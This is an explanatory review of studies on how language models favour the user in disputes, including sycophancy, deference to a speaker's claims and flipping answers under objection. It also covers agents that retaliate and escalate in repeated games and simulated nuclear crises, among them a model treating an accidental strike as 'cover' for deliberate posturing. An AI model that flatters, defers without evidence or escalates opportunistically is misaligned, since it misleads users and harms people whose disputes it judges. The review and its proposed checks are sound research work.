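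The researchers acknowledge that the scores don't establish a cause. A high score shows that a text activates the direction, not that training on the text makes a model more sycophantic. The highest-scoring dataset for OLMo consists of school maths problems about invented people, such as a Mr. Johnson who weighs his cattle to check a news report. Tülu's top dataset is similar, and in one typical problem a Mr. Johnson takes his children to the pool. Solving these problems doesn't involve flattery. The researchers noticed that high-scoring texts tend to contain named people and cheerful words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a friendly tone.

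The number of examples also doesn't measure their influence. In preference training, the model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and in all three families the chosen answers scored higher on average. A few hundred thousand such pairs could change a model more than their number suggests. The ranking of datasets can also depend on which checkpoint scores them. The rankings from the base and final models correlated at 0.91 for OLMo but only 0.18 for Tülu.

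To establish a cause, researchers would have to train copies of the same base model with and without the suspect data and compare how they judge both sides of a quarrel. The direction also comes from questions about politics, philosophy and language research, so it may not be the one that matters when Ruth and Daniel disagree over a mug.

Human preferences may have shaped the instruction-tuning data too, because larger models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizeable part of it. Yang and colleagues can't trace this influence, since the developers of those models don't publish their training recipes. As a first check, they scored a collection of human replies from Reddit, each paired with a reply that users liked less. The replies scored well below both kinds of training data, and the preferred ones scored only slightly above the others. But people wrote these replies, so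 the check doesn't test what preference-trained models pass on in the examples they write. A new model could still pick up a habit of pleasing from those examples before anyone has rated one of its answers.

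## Language models as judges of disputes

A model's preference for one side matters most when someone acts on its verdict. In a hypothetical case, Helen rents a flat from Omar. In January she tells him by message that the shower is leaking, and a plumber comes in March. By then damp has ruined a wall, and Omar keeps $600 of her deposit to repair it. Helen says he ignored her for two months. Omar says her message mentioned only "a bit of water", and that she never used the extractor fan though he had asked her to.

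Helen might ask a chatbot for advice, she and Omar might each consult one separately, or a company might have a model read both accounts and rule on the dispute. Role affects the model's judgment differently in each situation.

| Effect | One party asks | Each party asks separately | One model reads both accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring the user | Helps the party who asks | Helps each party in turn | Disappears if neither party is the user |
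| Facts that a narrator leaves out | Help the party who asks | Help each party in turn | Mostly reappear in the other account |
| Agreeing with a speaker's claim | Helps the party who asks | Helps each party in turn | May cancel if the model weighs both parties' claims together |
| Order, length and style of the accounts | No rival account to compare | No rival account to compare | Can favour either party |

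### One party asks

If only Helen asks, the first three effects all work in her favour, and nobody speaks for Omar. She will probably also send more than one message. *BayesBench* (2026) gives models AITA posts a piece at a time and compares their support for the poster with what the evidence so far justifies. Models gave unwarranted support in 72% of cases when the account defended the poster, 60% when it was neutral, and still 56% when it conceded fault.

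The researchers also sort a post's sentences by their role in the story. One category is the poster's own explanation, which can be an excuse or a justification. An excuse admits that the act looks bad but denies full responsibility ("I was exhausted and not thinking clearly"). A justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong. Both give the model a reason, which may be why defending the poster raised support in this study, although a bare denial of wrongdoing often backfired in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment.

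Models don't always err in the user's favour. In *What Did They Mean?*, 63 of 72 responses to ambiguous situations settled the ambiguity in some way. In 29 of those, the model turned the situation into a single story, either by building up the user's suspicion or by replacing it with an equally confident alternative. For example, if Helen suspects that Omar ignored her, a chatbot might agree or assure her that he was busy, without knowing either. Replacement was most common in questions about teachers and students (4 of 18) and rarest in questions about work (1 of 18).

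Several of the researchers behind ELEPHANT tested how one-sided support affects the person who receives it. The October 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports two preregistered experiments (the researchers had fixed their analysis in advance) with 1,604 participants. The version that *Science* published in March 2026 adds a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

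In the first experiment, participants imagined being the poster in one of four AITA dilemmas. Forum readers had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's conduct or sided with the forum, then rated on seven-point scales how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The experiment added for *Science* used the same dilemmas, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model set up either to endorse their conduct or to disapprove of it.

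| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, human or AI source | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The figures compare the endorsing reply with the disapproving one. The effect was smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already have settled opinions about their own quarrels. No outsider judged those conflicts, so the live chat is not evidence that participants became surer of something false. However, participants were less inclined to make peace after eight turns with a model that agreed with them than after eight turns with one that didn't.

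The experiments compared only endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that participants often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the 2.04 points came from the endorsing reply making people surer and how much from the disapproving reply making them less sure.

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to the same adviser. They trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among participants who saw the adviser as objective, and many described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair". Helen might therefore discount a friend's support but not a chatbot's.

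### Each party asks separately

If Omar also consults a chatbot, it may tell him that a landlord can't fix a leak he doesn't know is serious. In ELEPHANT, models often found neither narrator at fault, so Helen and Omar might each be told that the other is at fault.

In an exploratory analysis, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that 75% of participants' letters to the other person in their dispute apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving AI reply, but only 50% did after an endorsing one. If these rates held independently for both parties, neither would apologise or admit fault in about 6% of disputes when both advisers disapproved (0.25 × 0.25), and in 25% when both endorsed (0.5 × 0.5). This is a rough illustration, because the letters came from people on one side of a dispute, and whether one person apologises affects whether the other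 does.

The two biases work in opposite directions, so a mediator who saw both conversations might hope to cancel them by averaging the verdicts. For ratings of severity, the error of the average is

(S_V + S_P)/2 − S_N = ½[(S_V − S_N) − (S_N − S_P)],

which is half the difference between the victim part and the perpetrator part. In the invented ratings for the mug (6.1 after the victim's account, 5.2 after the neutral one and 4.9 after the perpetrator's), the average is 5.5, which is 0.3 too high. Averaging works only if complaints raise the rating as much as excuses lower it. In any case, Helen and Omar see only their own conversations, where nothing cancels.

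### One model reads both accounts

A model given both accounts has the details of the January message and the fan. If neither party is the user, sycophancy towards the user also can't bias its judgment. This benefit depends on how the software presents the dispute. A claims form might pass the model Omar's complaint as the user's message and Helen's reply as an attachment, which would recreate the "my side" and "their side" headings that swayed the models in Christian and Mazor's experiment. A moderation system handling a user's report of an insult has the same problem, since labelling the attacker "Me" cut blame by 8.2 points in the Wikipedia quarrels.

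*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model answers a question, then either receives a rival answer as a user's objection or sees both answers side by side and picks the one it judges more accurate. The researchers predicted that the model would accept the rival answer more often when it came as an objection. A company could run the same comparison on a dispute between two people, Helen and Omar. It would give the model Helen's account and a ruling in her favour, then add Omar's account either as an objection from the user or as a second document.

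A model can also treat a claim differently because someone in the dispute makes it. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, used 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In one version, the model had to say whether a statement was correct. In the other, it read a two-line dialogue in which Speaker 1 asked the question and Speaker 2 gave the same answer, then had to say whether Speaker 2 was correct.

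With the dialogue, GPT-4o mini accepted true answers more often (75.1%, up from 60.2%) but also accepted more false ones (32.7%, up from 19.7%). Its average accuracy rose by only one point, so anyone checking accuracy alone would have missed the change. Mistral Small 3 and Gemma 3 12B shifted in the same direction. Llama 3.1 8B became slightly more critical of the speaker instead.

Rabbani and colleagues then said that each correct answer was incorrect and told the model to reevaluate. Accuracy fell sharply in every model, and for Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 31.3% to 0.1% on true statements. Because they challenged only correct answers, accuracy could not rise, so the design exaggerates the fall a little. But a model that changes its answer after an objection containing no evidence would decide Helen's case in favour of whoever complained last.

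### Deferring to people in a conflict

Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, extended the comparison to nine sets of questions and to real conflicts. Their Dialogic Deference Score is

DDS = (A_C − A_T) − (A_I − A_F).

A_T and A_F are the model's accuracy on true and false statements, and A_C and A_I are its accuracy when speakers make the same true and false claims. Accepting a false claim lowers accuracy, so the score adds the rise in acceptance of true claims to the rise in acceptance of false ones when a speaker makes them. Half the score is the average rise, so a score of 30 means that the model agrees about 15 points more often when a speaker makes the claim.

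The real conflicts come from r/AmIOverreacting, a forum where people post screenshots of a conversation and ask whether they overreacted to the other person. The researchers replaced "I" and "me" with speaker labels in 280 posts. They wrote a judgment about the other person ("Speaker 1 is overreacting" or "Speaker 1 is not overreacting") and presented it either as a bare statement or as a remark by the poster.

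| Model | DDS on the nine question sets | DDS on real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.6 | +57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | +6.5 | +31.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +23.1 | +86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +29.9 | +68.6 |

Every model deferred most on the real conflicts. There, GPT-4o accepted judgments about 29 points more often when they were presented as the poster's than when they had no speaker. On the other material, especially graduate-level science (−53), it accepted claims less often when they were attributed to a speaker. Testing it on factual questions would therefore have given a misleading picture of how it handles disputes.

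The researchers decided which judgments were correct by inverting the forum's verdict, so if readers thought the poster wasn't overreacting, the researchers assumed the other person was. This assumption is weak, since both people can be calm or both unreasonable. It hardly affects the score, which adds together the changes in acceptance for both judgments of each conversation, so swapping which one counts as correct leaves the total the same. It does affect the accuracy figures, which are low for all four models.

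This result may arise because the models defer to anyone who makes a claim, as the researchers believe, or because they trust the poster in particular. The researchers report that the effect reversed when they asked about the other party's judgment instead, and they take this as support for their explanation. The reversal seems to fit trust in the poster better, because the background to each conversation came from the poster, even after the researchers had removed the "I". When a model reads both Helen's and Omar's claims, general deference would help both parties and might cancel out, but trust in whoever supplied the background would help only one of them.

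Changing the speakers' names to suggest a different gender or ethnicity made little difference, moving GPT-4o mini's score on TruthfulQA by between −5.2 and +2.4 from its baseline of 28.0. Calling Speaker 2 "LLM" instead lowered the score by 16.2 points. The resulting score of 11.8 still indicates deference, although Rabbani and colleagues describe the change as a swing from deference to scepticism. They suggest that models treat contradicting a person as worse than contradicting an AI. If so, a model might give a tenant's own message more weight than an identical one from the landlord's automated assistant.

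They also tested remedies on Qwen2.5 7B. Telling the model to be honest cut its score on the nine question sets from 33.8 to 10.4, but made it too sceptical on three of them. Fine-tuning it on example answers cut the score to 9.7 and raised accuracy by 22 points. But the fine-tuned model agreed with everything on the real conflicts, which weren't in its training data.

### Arbitration

Some companies already use language models on formal disputes. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) provides arbitrators, private judges whom the parties to a dispute agree to use instead of a court. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the AAA announced a system for two-party construction disputes with no live hearing. It trained the system on past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled.

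The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a system for arbitrating disputes, which both parties must agree to use. Each party submits its claims, evidence and legal arguments. The system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries and comment on them. The system then analyses the main issues and drafts an award (the decision). A human arbitrator reviews and revises the analysis and the draft before issuing the final version. The parties never see the system's analysis or draft.

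The system therefore reads both accounts, and a person makes the decision. The process protects the parties better in its early steps than in its later ones. For example, a contractor could object if a summary left out a late delivery, but only the arbitrator could notice if the analysis gave the delivery too little weight.

The AAA advertises that its AI arbitrator delivers decisions 20–25% sooner and savings of 35% or more in two-party construction disputes. The law firm Dechert notes that the association considers the tool "not suitable", at least for now, for disputes with live witnesses or complex factual issues. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an assessment by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent. Figures from before then can't come from completed cases, and savings in time or money wouldn't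 show whether the parties would get the same result if they changed places.

A companion product is more exposed to role effects. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning to predict how an arbitrator might decide a documents-only construction dispute. Only one party uses it, uploading the claims and counterclaims and checking the summaries. The forecast isn't binding, and no human arbitrator reviews it. The association calls the simulator "neutral by design" because it evaluates both sides' material in a balanced way.

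Even a model that weighs both sides evenly can't account for facts the user left out of the opponent's case. A company that asks a model to forecast the outcome of a dispute may omit inconvenient facts even when it wants to be accurate, as participants did in the 1997 retelling experiments. If it treats the forecast as a neutral opinion, it may reject a reasonable settlement. It could reduce this risk by having a colleague prepare the opponent's case from the opponent's own letters.

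### A check that a deployer can run

Suppose a letting agency wants a model to propose how landlords and tenants should split repair costs. The agency can test whether the proposal depends on the parties' roles by changing only the roles. For the dispute over the wall, the model reads both full accounts and estimates what percentage of the $600 Helen should pay.

The agency tests four versions of the dispute. Omar's account has the heading "My side" in two of them and Helen's has it in the other two. In each pair, one version puts Omar's account first and the other puts Helen's first. In a fifth version, the model reads a neutral retelling that contains every fact from both accounts, calls the parties "Party A" and "Party B" and avoids words such as "victim" and "neglect". The agency runs each version ten times to allow for randomness. The averages below are invented.

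| "My side" | First account | Helen's share |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's | Omar's | 70% |
| Omar's | Helen's | 66% |
| Helen's | Omar's | 44% |
| Helen's | Helen's | 40% |
| Neutral retelling | None | 50% |

On average, Helen pays 68% of the $600 when Omar is the user, 50% in the neutral version, and 42% when she is the user. The gap between the two users' versions is 26 points, or $156. The order of the accounts matters less. Helen pays 57% on average when Omar's account comes first and 53% when hers does.

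The agency then compares these differences with how much the model's answers vary between runs. If the answers to each version have a standard deviation of about 6 points, the difference between two averages of 20 runs has a standard error of √(6²/20 + 6²/20) = 1.9 points. The 26-point gap is far larger than that, but the 4-point effect of order is only about twice the standard error, so it could be noise.

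Next, the agency needs a rule that it has set in advance. One possible rule sends the dispute to a person if any of the following is true:

- changing the user moves the split by more than 10 points
- the party who pays the larger share changes with the user
- the neutral result lies outside the range of the other four
- the model's explanation relies on a fact that neither account contains.

Helen's case meets the first two conditions, so a person decides it. The agency should set the limit (10 points here) by running the check on disputes that people have already settled, since a limit that is too low would refer almost every case to a person. Many of the referrals will be close cases, where models' verdicts are least stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva distinguish flips that change whether the narrator is to blame from flips that only change how widely the blame is shared. An agency that uses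 verdicts instead of percentages could refer the first kind to a person and record the second.

If a dispute passes, the neutral result is a better final answer than the average of the other four. That average would charge Helen 55% instead of 50%, because the model favoured Omar more strongly than it favoured her.

The agency should also ask the model, in a separate question, to rate the damage to the wall on a seven-point scale of seriousness. If the rating is 5.4 when Omar is the user and 5.3 when Helen is, the model's judgment of the harm is nearly the same for both, and only its judgment of who is responsible changes. The person who takes over can then concentrate on the January message and the fan rather than the repair bill. That person should read the two accounts before seeing the model's proposals, since people in the *Science* experiments were swayed more by advice they thought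 objective.

### What the check misses

The check detects only inconsistency, so a model that wrongly charged tenants 80% in every version would pass. A model that favours landlords because of the word "landlord" would also pass, as would one that favours whoever suffered the loss, since Omar owns the damaged wall in all five versions. Swapping names and genders would reveal some of these biases, but the agency would have to compare the model's answers with human decisions to find the rest.

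The model also can't supply facts that both accounts leave out. Perhaps the plumber told Omar in February that he was fully booked, or an earlier tenant complained about the same shower. The model will produce a percentage even without this information. Asking it which missing document would most change its answer can reveal such gaps, but someone then has to obtain the document.

When only one party has given an account, the agency can't swap the sides. It could have a model write the missing account, but ELEPHANT's rewritten posts often lost important details, and an invented account from Helen would contain whatever the model assumes tenants say. The agency should ask Helen for her account instead, and have a person handle the case if she doesn't reply. A model that writes the neutral retelling can also slant it, for example by saying that Helen "failed to use" the fan.

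The agency also has to make the swap before the first step that involves a model. Many systems summarise long documents before judging them. If the model is told that Omar is the user when it writes the summaries, and the agency changes the headings only afterwards, all five versions will contain the same slanted summaries and the gap will look small.

Finally, the check covers only one verdict, but a dispute can continue after it. Suppose Omar objects three times to paying half, while Helen accepts the proposal. A model that shifts its proposal in response to repeated objections could end up charging her 70%, even though it passed the check at 50%. To test for this, the agency would have to send the model the same objection from each party in turn and compare how far its proposal moves.

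## Language models as agents that retaliate

An agent can act on its own judgment, whereas Helen and Omar could only argue with a model's proposal. An agent may control a budget, a calendar or a shared folder, and it can retaliate if another agent harms it. Suppose two delivery companies use agents to book slots at the same loading dock. One agent books late and delays the other company's lorry by 10 minutes, and the second agent decides to answer with an equal delay. If the second agent judges harm differently as victim and as perpetrator, the delay it picks won't equal the one it suffered.

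### Misjudging the size of a harm

Say that an agent counts harm it receives at *v* times its true size and harm it causes at *p* times. It suffers a harm *H* and looks for a reply *R* that seems equal. The harm looks to the agent like *vH* and the reply like *pR*, so

*pR* = *vH*, which gives *R* = (*v*/*p*) × *H*.

If the agent overrates the harm it suffers or underrates the harm it causes, *v*/*p* is above 1, and it retaliates with more harm than it received even though it was trying to match it. An opponent with the same bias then retaliates with even more.

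An agent may also hold back. Let *g* be the share of an apparently equal reply that it actually delivers. Each harm is then

*r* = *g* × (*v*/*p*)

times the one before it, and the *n*th reply is *rⁿ* times the first harm. The number *r* is the escalation factor.

With *v* = 1.08 and *p* = 0.9, *v*/*p* is 1.2. If neither agent holds back, the delay grows from 10 minutes to 12, then to 14.4, and the tenth reply is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times the first harm, or 62 minutes. If both agents deliver only 80% of the harm that seems equal to them, *r* falls to 0.96 and the tenth reply is about 0.66 times the first harm, or just under 7 minutes. To keep the delays from growing, each agent has to hold back at least a sixth of the harm it judges equal (*g* = 1/1.2).

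Retaliation can add up to a lot of harm even when each reply is smaller than the last. The first delay and the ten replies total about 32 times the original harm without restraint, 11 times with exactly equal replies and 9 times with *g* = 0.8. If the agent had not replied to the first delay, the total would have been just the original harm.

The two agents needn't share a factor. Over one reply from each, the harm changes by the product of their factors, so an agent at 1.2 facing one at 0.8 produces a slow decline. One restrained party can therefore contain a biased one. (Severity ratings from the two sides would be natural estimates of *v* and *p*, except that a 6 on a seven-point scale doesn't mean twice the harm of a 3.)

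### Misjudging the blame

An agent also has to decide whether to retaliate at all. It may ignore a delay if it blames the traffic, but retaliate if it blames the other agent. If blame depends on the agent's role, as it did when models judged a failed task as its executor and as its reviewer, agents could retaliate more often even if each retaliation were proportionate.

If each harm draws a reply with probability *q* and the exchange otherwise ends, the expected number of replies is *q*/(1 − *q*). Raising *q* from 0.6 to 0.8 increases that number from 1.5 to 4.

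The two biases can also combine. With *r* = 1.2 and *q* = 0.8, the average size of the tenth reply, counting exchanges that have ended as zero, is 0.8¹⁰ × 6.2 ≈ 0.66 times the first harm. That is the same average as with *g* = 0.8, but here about 89% of exchanges end before the tenth reply, and the other 11% reach it with a delay of 62 minutes. A study that reported only the average would miss the exchanges that escalated.

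### Pressing on a finger

People can escalate even when they are trying to match what they received. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's finger through a lever. They told each person to match the force they had just felt, and neither person in a pair knew the other's instructions. The first press was 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. The force grew by an average of 38% a turn (*r* of about 1.38 in the terms used above), a rise of 3.2 newtons over eight turns.

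To find out why, the researchers tested another 12 people alone. When these people matched a force by pressing on their own finger, they pressed too hard. When they controlled the same force through a joystick, they matched it much more accurately. The researchers concluded that the brain predicts the effect of its own movements and discounts it, so a force feels about half as strong to the person producing it. *p* can therefore be below 1 without anyone feeling wronged or making excuses. A language model has no sense of touch, so only the arithmetic applies to agents.

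Even in people, the growth in force has a limit. Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, found that people reproduced forces below 2 newtons too strongly and larger ones too weakly. They then had 16 pairs, separated by a curtain, pass a force back and forth, starting at 2 to 10 newtons. The forces converged, in one sample pair at 2 to 3 newtons. The pairs in the 2003 experiment had started far lower and ended near that level, so that experiment may have recorded only the rise toward it.

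When pairs sat face to face, 22 of 30 people pressed much more weakly than their partners had, and their exchanges quickly faded. Takagi and colleagues suggest several causes, including the partner's gaze and the closeness of a stranger. The escalation factor can therefore depend on the size of the harm and on the setting, so multiplying by 1.2 ten times is reliable only if nothing else changes.

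### One defection in a repeated game

Most evidence on how language models respond to harm comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting in any single round, so cooperation depends on the players expecting to meet again.

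In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated again. When told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3. Because the defection and the points lost were the same both times, this is the clearest sign in any of these games that blame affects retaliation.

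It is a weaker sign than it looks, because GPT-4 may not have been retaliating. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned the most points. Defecting throughout is also the self-interested choice when both players know which round is the last. The model may simply have taken the remark about mistakes as a hint that cooperation was expected.

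Self-interest is a weaker explanation for retaliation in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), where mutual cooperation paid each player $200 and mutual defection $100. Two agents told to care about fairness cooperated with each other nearly all the time. But when a fair agent cooperated and its opponent defected, the fair agent cooperated in the next round only about 2% of the time, slightly less often than an agent told to be selfish. A concern for fairness seems to have made the model more likely to punish defection.

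Other early results were mixed. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do, though Llama 3 played much like Grim Trigger, a strategy that defects for the rest of the game once its opponent defects.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran larger tournaments. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after any round, so the models could not know which round would be last. The models mostly played against ten programmed strategies. In one tournament, the researchers repeatedly added a player that moved at random. In the last tournament, three language models played one another, a random player and a program that estimates its opponent's strategy. The table gives the share of rounds in which a model cooperated after both players had cooperated, and the share after it had cooperated and its opponent had defected.

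| Model | Tournament | After mutual cooperation | After opponent's defection | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% chance of ending | 99.2% | 15.5% | 83.7 |
| | 25% chance of ending | 99.5% | 18.5% | 81.0 |
| | 10%, random player kept in | 99.3% | 23.4% | 75.9 |
| | Mostly language models | 99.6% | 47.3% | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% chance of ending | 99.2% | 3.4% | 95.8 |
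| | 25% chance of ending | 98.1% | 1.7% | 96.4 |
| | 10%, random player kept in | 99.1% | 11.0% | 88.1 |
| | Mostly language models | 99.2% | 9.1% | 90.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mostly language models | 98.7% | 62.6% | 36.1 |

The last column measures retaliation better than the rate after a defection does, because it accounts for how often the model cooperates anyway. In a further tournament, where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini never cooperated after either a defection or mutual cooperation. The drop was therefore zero, and Gemini was exploiting every opponent rather than retaliating. GPT-4o mini's 16.7% in that tournament is based on about six cases, five of which ended in retaliation.

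Models forgave more when a random player was always present, and Payne and Alloui-Cros write that Gemini "learned to forgive the random defections". It could hardly have learned this, since each prompt contained only the history of the current match and the model could not know who else was in the tournament. The increase may instead reflect the change in opponents, as a model may respond differently to an erratic opponent than to a steady exploiter. This may also explain the higher forgiveness rates in the last tournament. The researchers also ran each tournament only once.

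*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) presents the same kind of game as a moral decision and tests whether a partner's breach leads an agent to commit one too. In the prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B rarely cooperated, whatever the opponent did. An agent that defects against everyone will also defect after being harmed, so those defections are not evidence of retaliation.

In all of these games, a player can only cooperate or defect, so no reply can be 1.2 times as large as the harm that prompted it. Researchers can use the prisoner's dilemma to test whether blame makes retaliation more likely, but not whether a victim's reply is too large.

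### Replies that can vary in size

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes closer to measuring the size of retaliation. Two agents each choose a number, and raising one's own number cuts the other's profit. Under the profit formula, the pair does best when each chooses 3.75. In round 6 the researchers made the opponent jump to 5.625, which is 1.875 above that level, and the model responded with 5.0, which is 1.25 above it. Measured by distance from 3.75, the model's response was about two thirds the size of the offence.

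Self-interest alone accounts for three quarters of the model's increase in that reply, so most of it wasn't punishment. The most profitable number against an opponent at 5.625 is (15 − 5.625)/2 ≈ 4.69. In the next round the opponent dropped to 2.5 as a peace offering, and the model went back to 3.75, although 6.25 would have earned it the most. A single run can't establish a rate, but in this one the exchange shrank and then ended.

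Retaliation is easier to identify when the agent has to give something up to retaliate. In a public goods game, players pay into a shared pot that benefits everybody, and in some versions they can then pay to reduce another player's earnings. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gave this game to models of several sizes. When people punish generous players, it can be revenge for punishment they received earlier. Most of the models also punished generous players, but they did so from the first round, before anyone had punished them. The correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12 at every size, so the models were not retaliating.

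Models also punish when nobody has harmed them. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), agents watched one player split $30 with another. They could accept the split and keep $10, or spend part of it to wipe out the first player's share. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 punished often, and Qwen-2.5 rarely. *Outraged AI* (2025) uses a similar game because the punisher, unlike the victim of a defection, has lost nothing. Reputation also plays a part. Simulated onlookers in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) punished 16 percentage points less often when their decisions were private.

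A model's punishment rate as a victim should be compared with its rate as a bystander. If a model punishes a cheat 60% of the time as a bystander and 65% of the time as the victim, being harmed has added only 5 percentage points.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) has the design closest to this comparison, with one game for victims and another for onlookers. As a victim, the model starts with 100 points and gives 50 to a partner, who receives double and gives nothing back. The model now has 50 points and the partner has 200, and the model can remove 30 of the partner's points by giving up 6 of its own. As an onlooker, the model belongs to a group of three and can punish another member. The number of players changes along with the role, and the model never plays the cheat. Because the penalty has a fixed size, the design could show whether victims punish more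 often but not whether they punish too much.

A victim can also fail to retaliate. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation in which one agent attacked another of its own type without provocation and took 6 of its 20 health points. The attacks continued for several more rounds. The injured agent never struck back and spent its turns proposing joint hunts to a third group, which ignored it and eventually killed it. The researchers had told both agents to care about their own survival. This is one case picked for illustration.

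### Simulated nuclear crises

Games about war give agents a wider range of replies. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Each action had a value between −95 and 1,000 that the models never saw.

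The models escalated readily. After 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. For de-escalation after the use of tactical nuclear weapons, the paper gives a rate of 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another. The remaining cases weren't all retaliation, because some opponents stayed at the same level. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

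Payne finds the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the instructions partly explain it. In one scenario, players were told that backing down would look like weakness and lose them their allies. In another, the rising power was told that this was its moment. Escalation also won territory, which decided the games. A model that escalated may have been following its instructions rather than overestimating the harm it had suffered.

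The simulation builds in two of the asymmetries between victims and perpetrators, one of which concerns intent. At nuclear levels, the software sometimes replaced a chosen action with one that was one to three steps more severe, and only the player responsible knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. The players responsible could have explained, but some saw an advantage instead. Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks were accidents in which the software replaced a lesser strike or threat with the most severe action available.

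The players' memory was also asymmetric. Each player saw a list of what its opponent had announced and done over the last five turns. The list left out the player's own conduct. When the opponent had gone far beyond its announcement at a nuclear level, the software kept that betrayal on the list for longer, fading by about 15% a turn. Human victims tend to bring up earlier offences, and the list reminded every player of its opponent's. Some of the escalation could therefore come from the list rather than from the models.

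Models also differed when they played against themselves. Claude's game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2's game ran for all 40 turns, and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one side was slowly losing territory. Payne sees such contrasts as evidence that the player matters more than the situation. But the two games used different scenarios, so both the model and the scenario could have contributed to the difference.

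GPT-5.2 also showed less restraint in games with a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline, which means moving nuclear weapons forward, and 900 with one, which lies between threatening cities and a final warning. If *g* measures restraint, it was not a fixed property of this model. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the change can't be attributed to the deadlines alone. The values on the ladder only rank the actions. Going from 450 to 900 doesn't double the harm, so these games can't be used to calculate an escalation factor.

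### The step from judging to retaliating

None of these experiments put a model in the roles of victim, perpetrator and onlooker for the same harm and compared its replies. The evidence that role changes a model's judgment and the evidence that agents sometimes retaliate therefore come from separate studies. The claim that this change in judgment makes agents escalate is an inference, and it could be wrong in several ways.

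Players in games with exact payoffs have little to misjudge, because they can see how many points they lost and that a defection was a choice. A bias in *v* or *p* may show up only when a harm has no numerical value, such as an insulting message or the deletion of a week's notes from a shared folder. If so, the games understate the risk for agents at work. It is equally possible that models in such cases fall back on a simple rule, such as splitting the difference.

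Training may also make agents forgiving. Claude 3 Haiku resumed cooperation after most defections, and Payne suspects that preference training explains GPT-5.2's restraint, though he can't check this from outside OpenAI. The same training could make an agent less forgiving when it acts for someone else. If it has learned to take its user's side, it might treat a delay to its own company's lorry as more serious than a delay to the other company's.

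A model's actions may not match its judgments. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 accurately described how opponents were exploiting its restraint but remained restrained. A model could likewise rate a harm as severe and inexcusable when asked, yet do nothing about it. A model that judges both sides evenly may still escalate because escalating helps it win.

### An experiment that would test it

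The researcher could use the loading dock as the setting and write one log in which agent A's late booking delays agent B's lorry by 20 minutes. A model would get the log in three versions that differ only in whether the model is A, B or a third agent that shares the dock. In each version, the researcher would ask the model what delay to A's lorry would exactly equal the harm to B.

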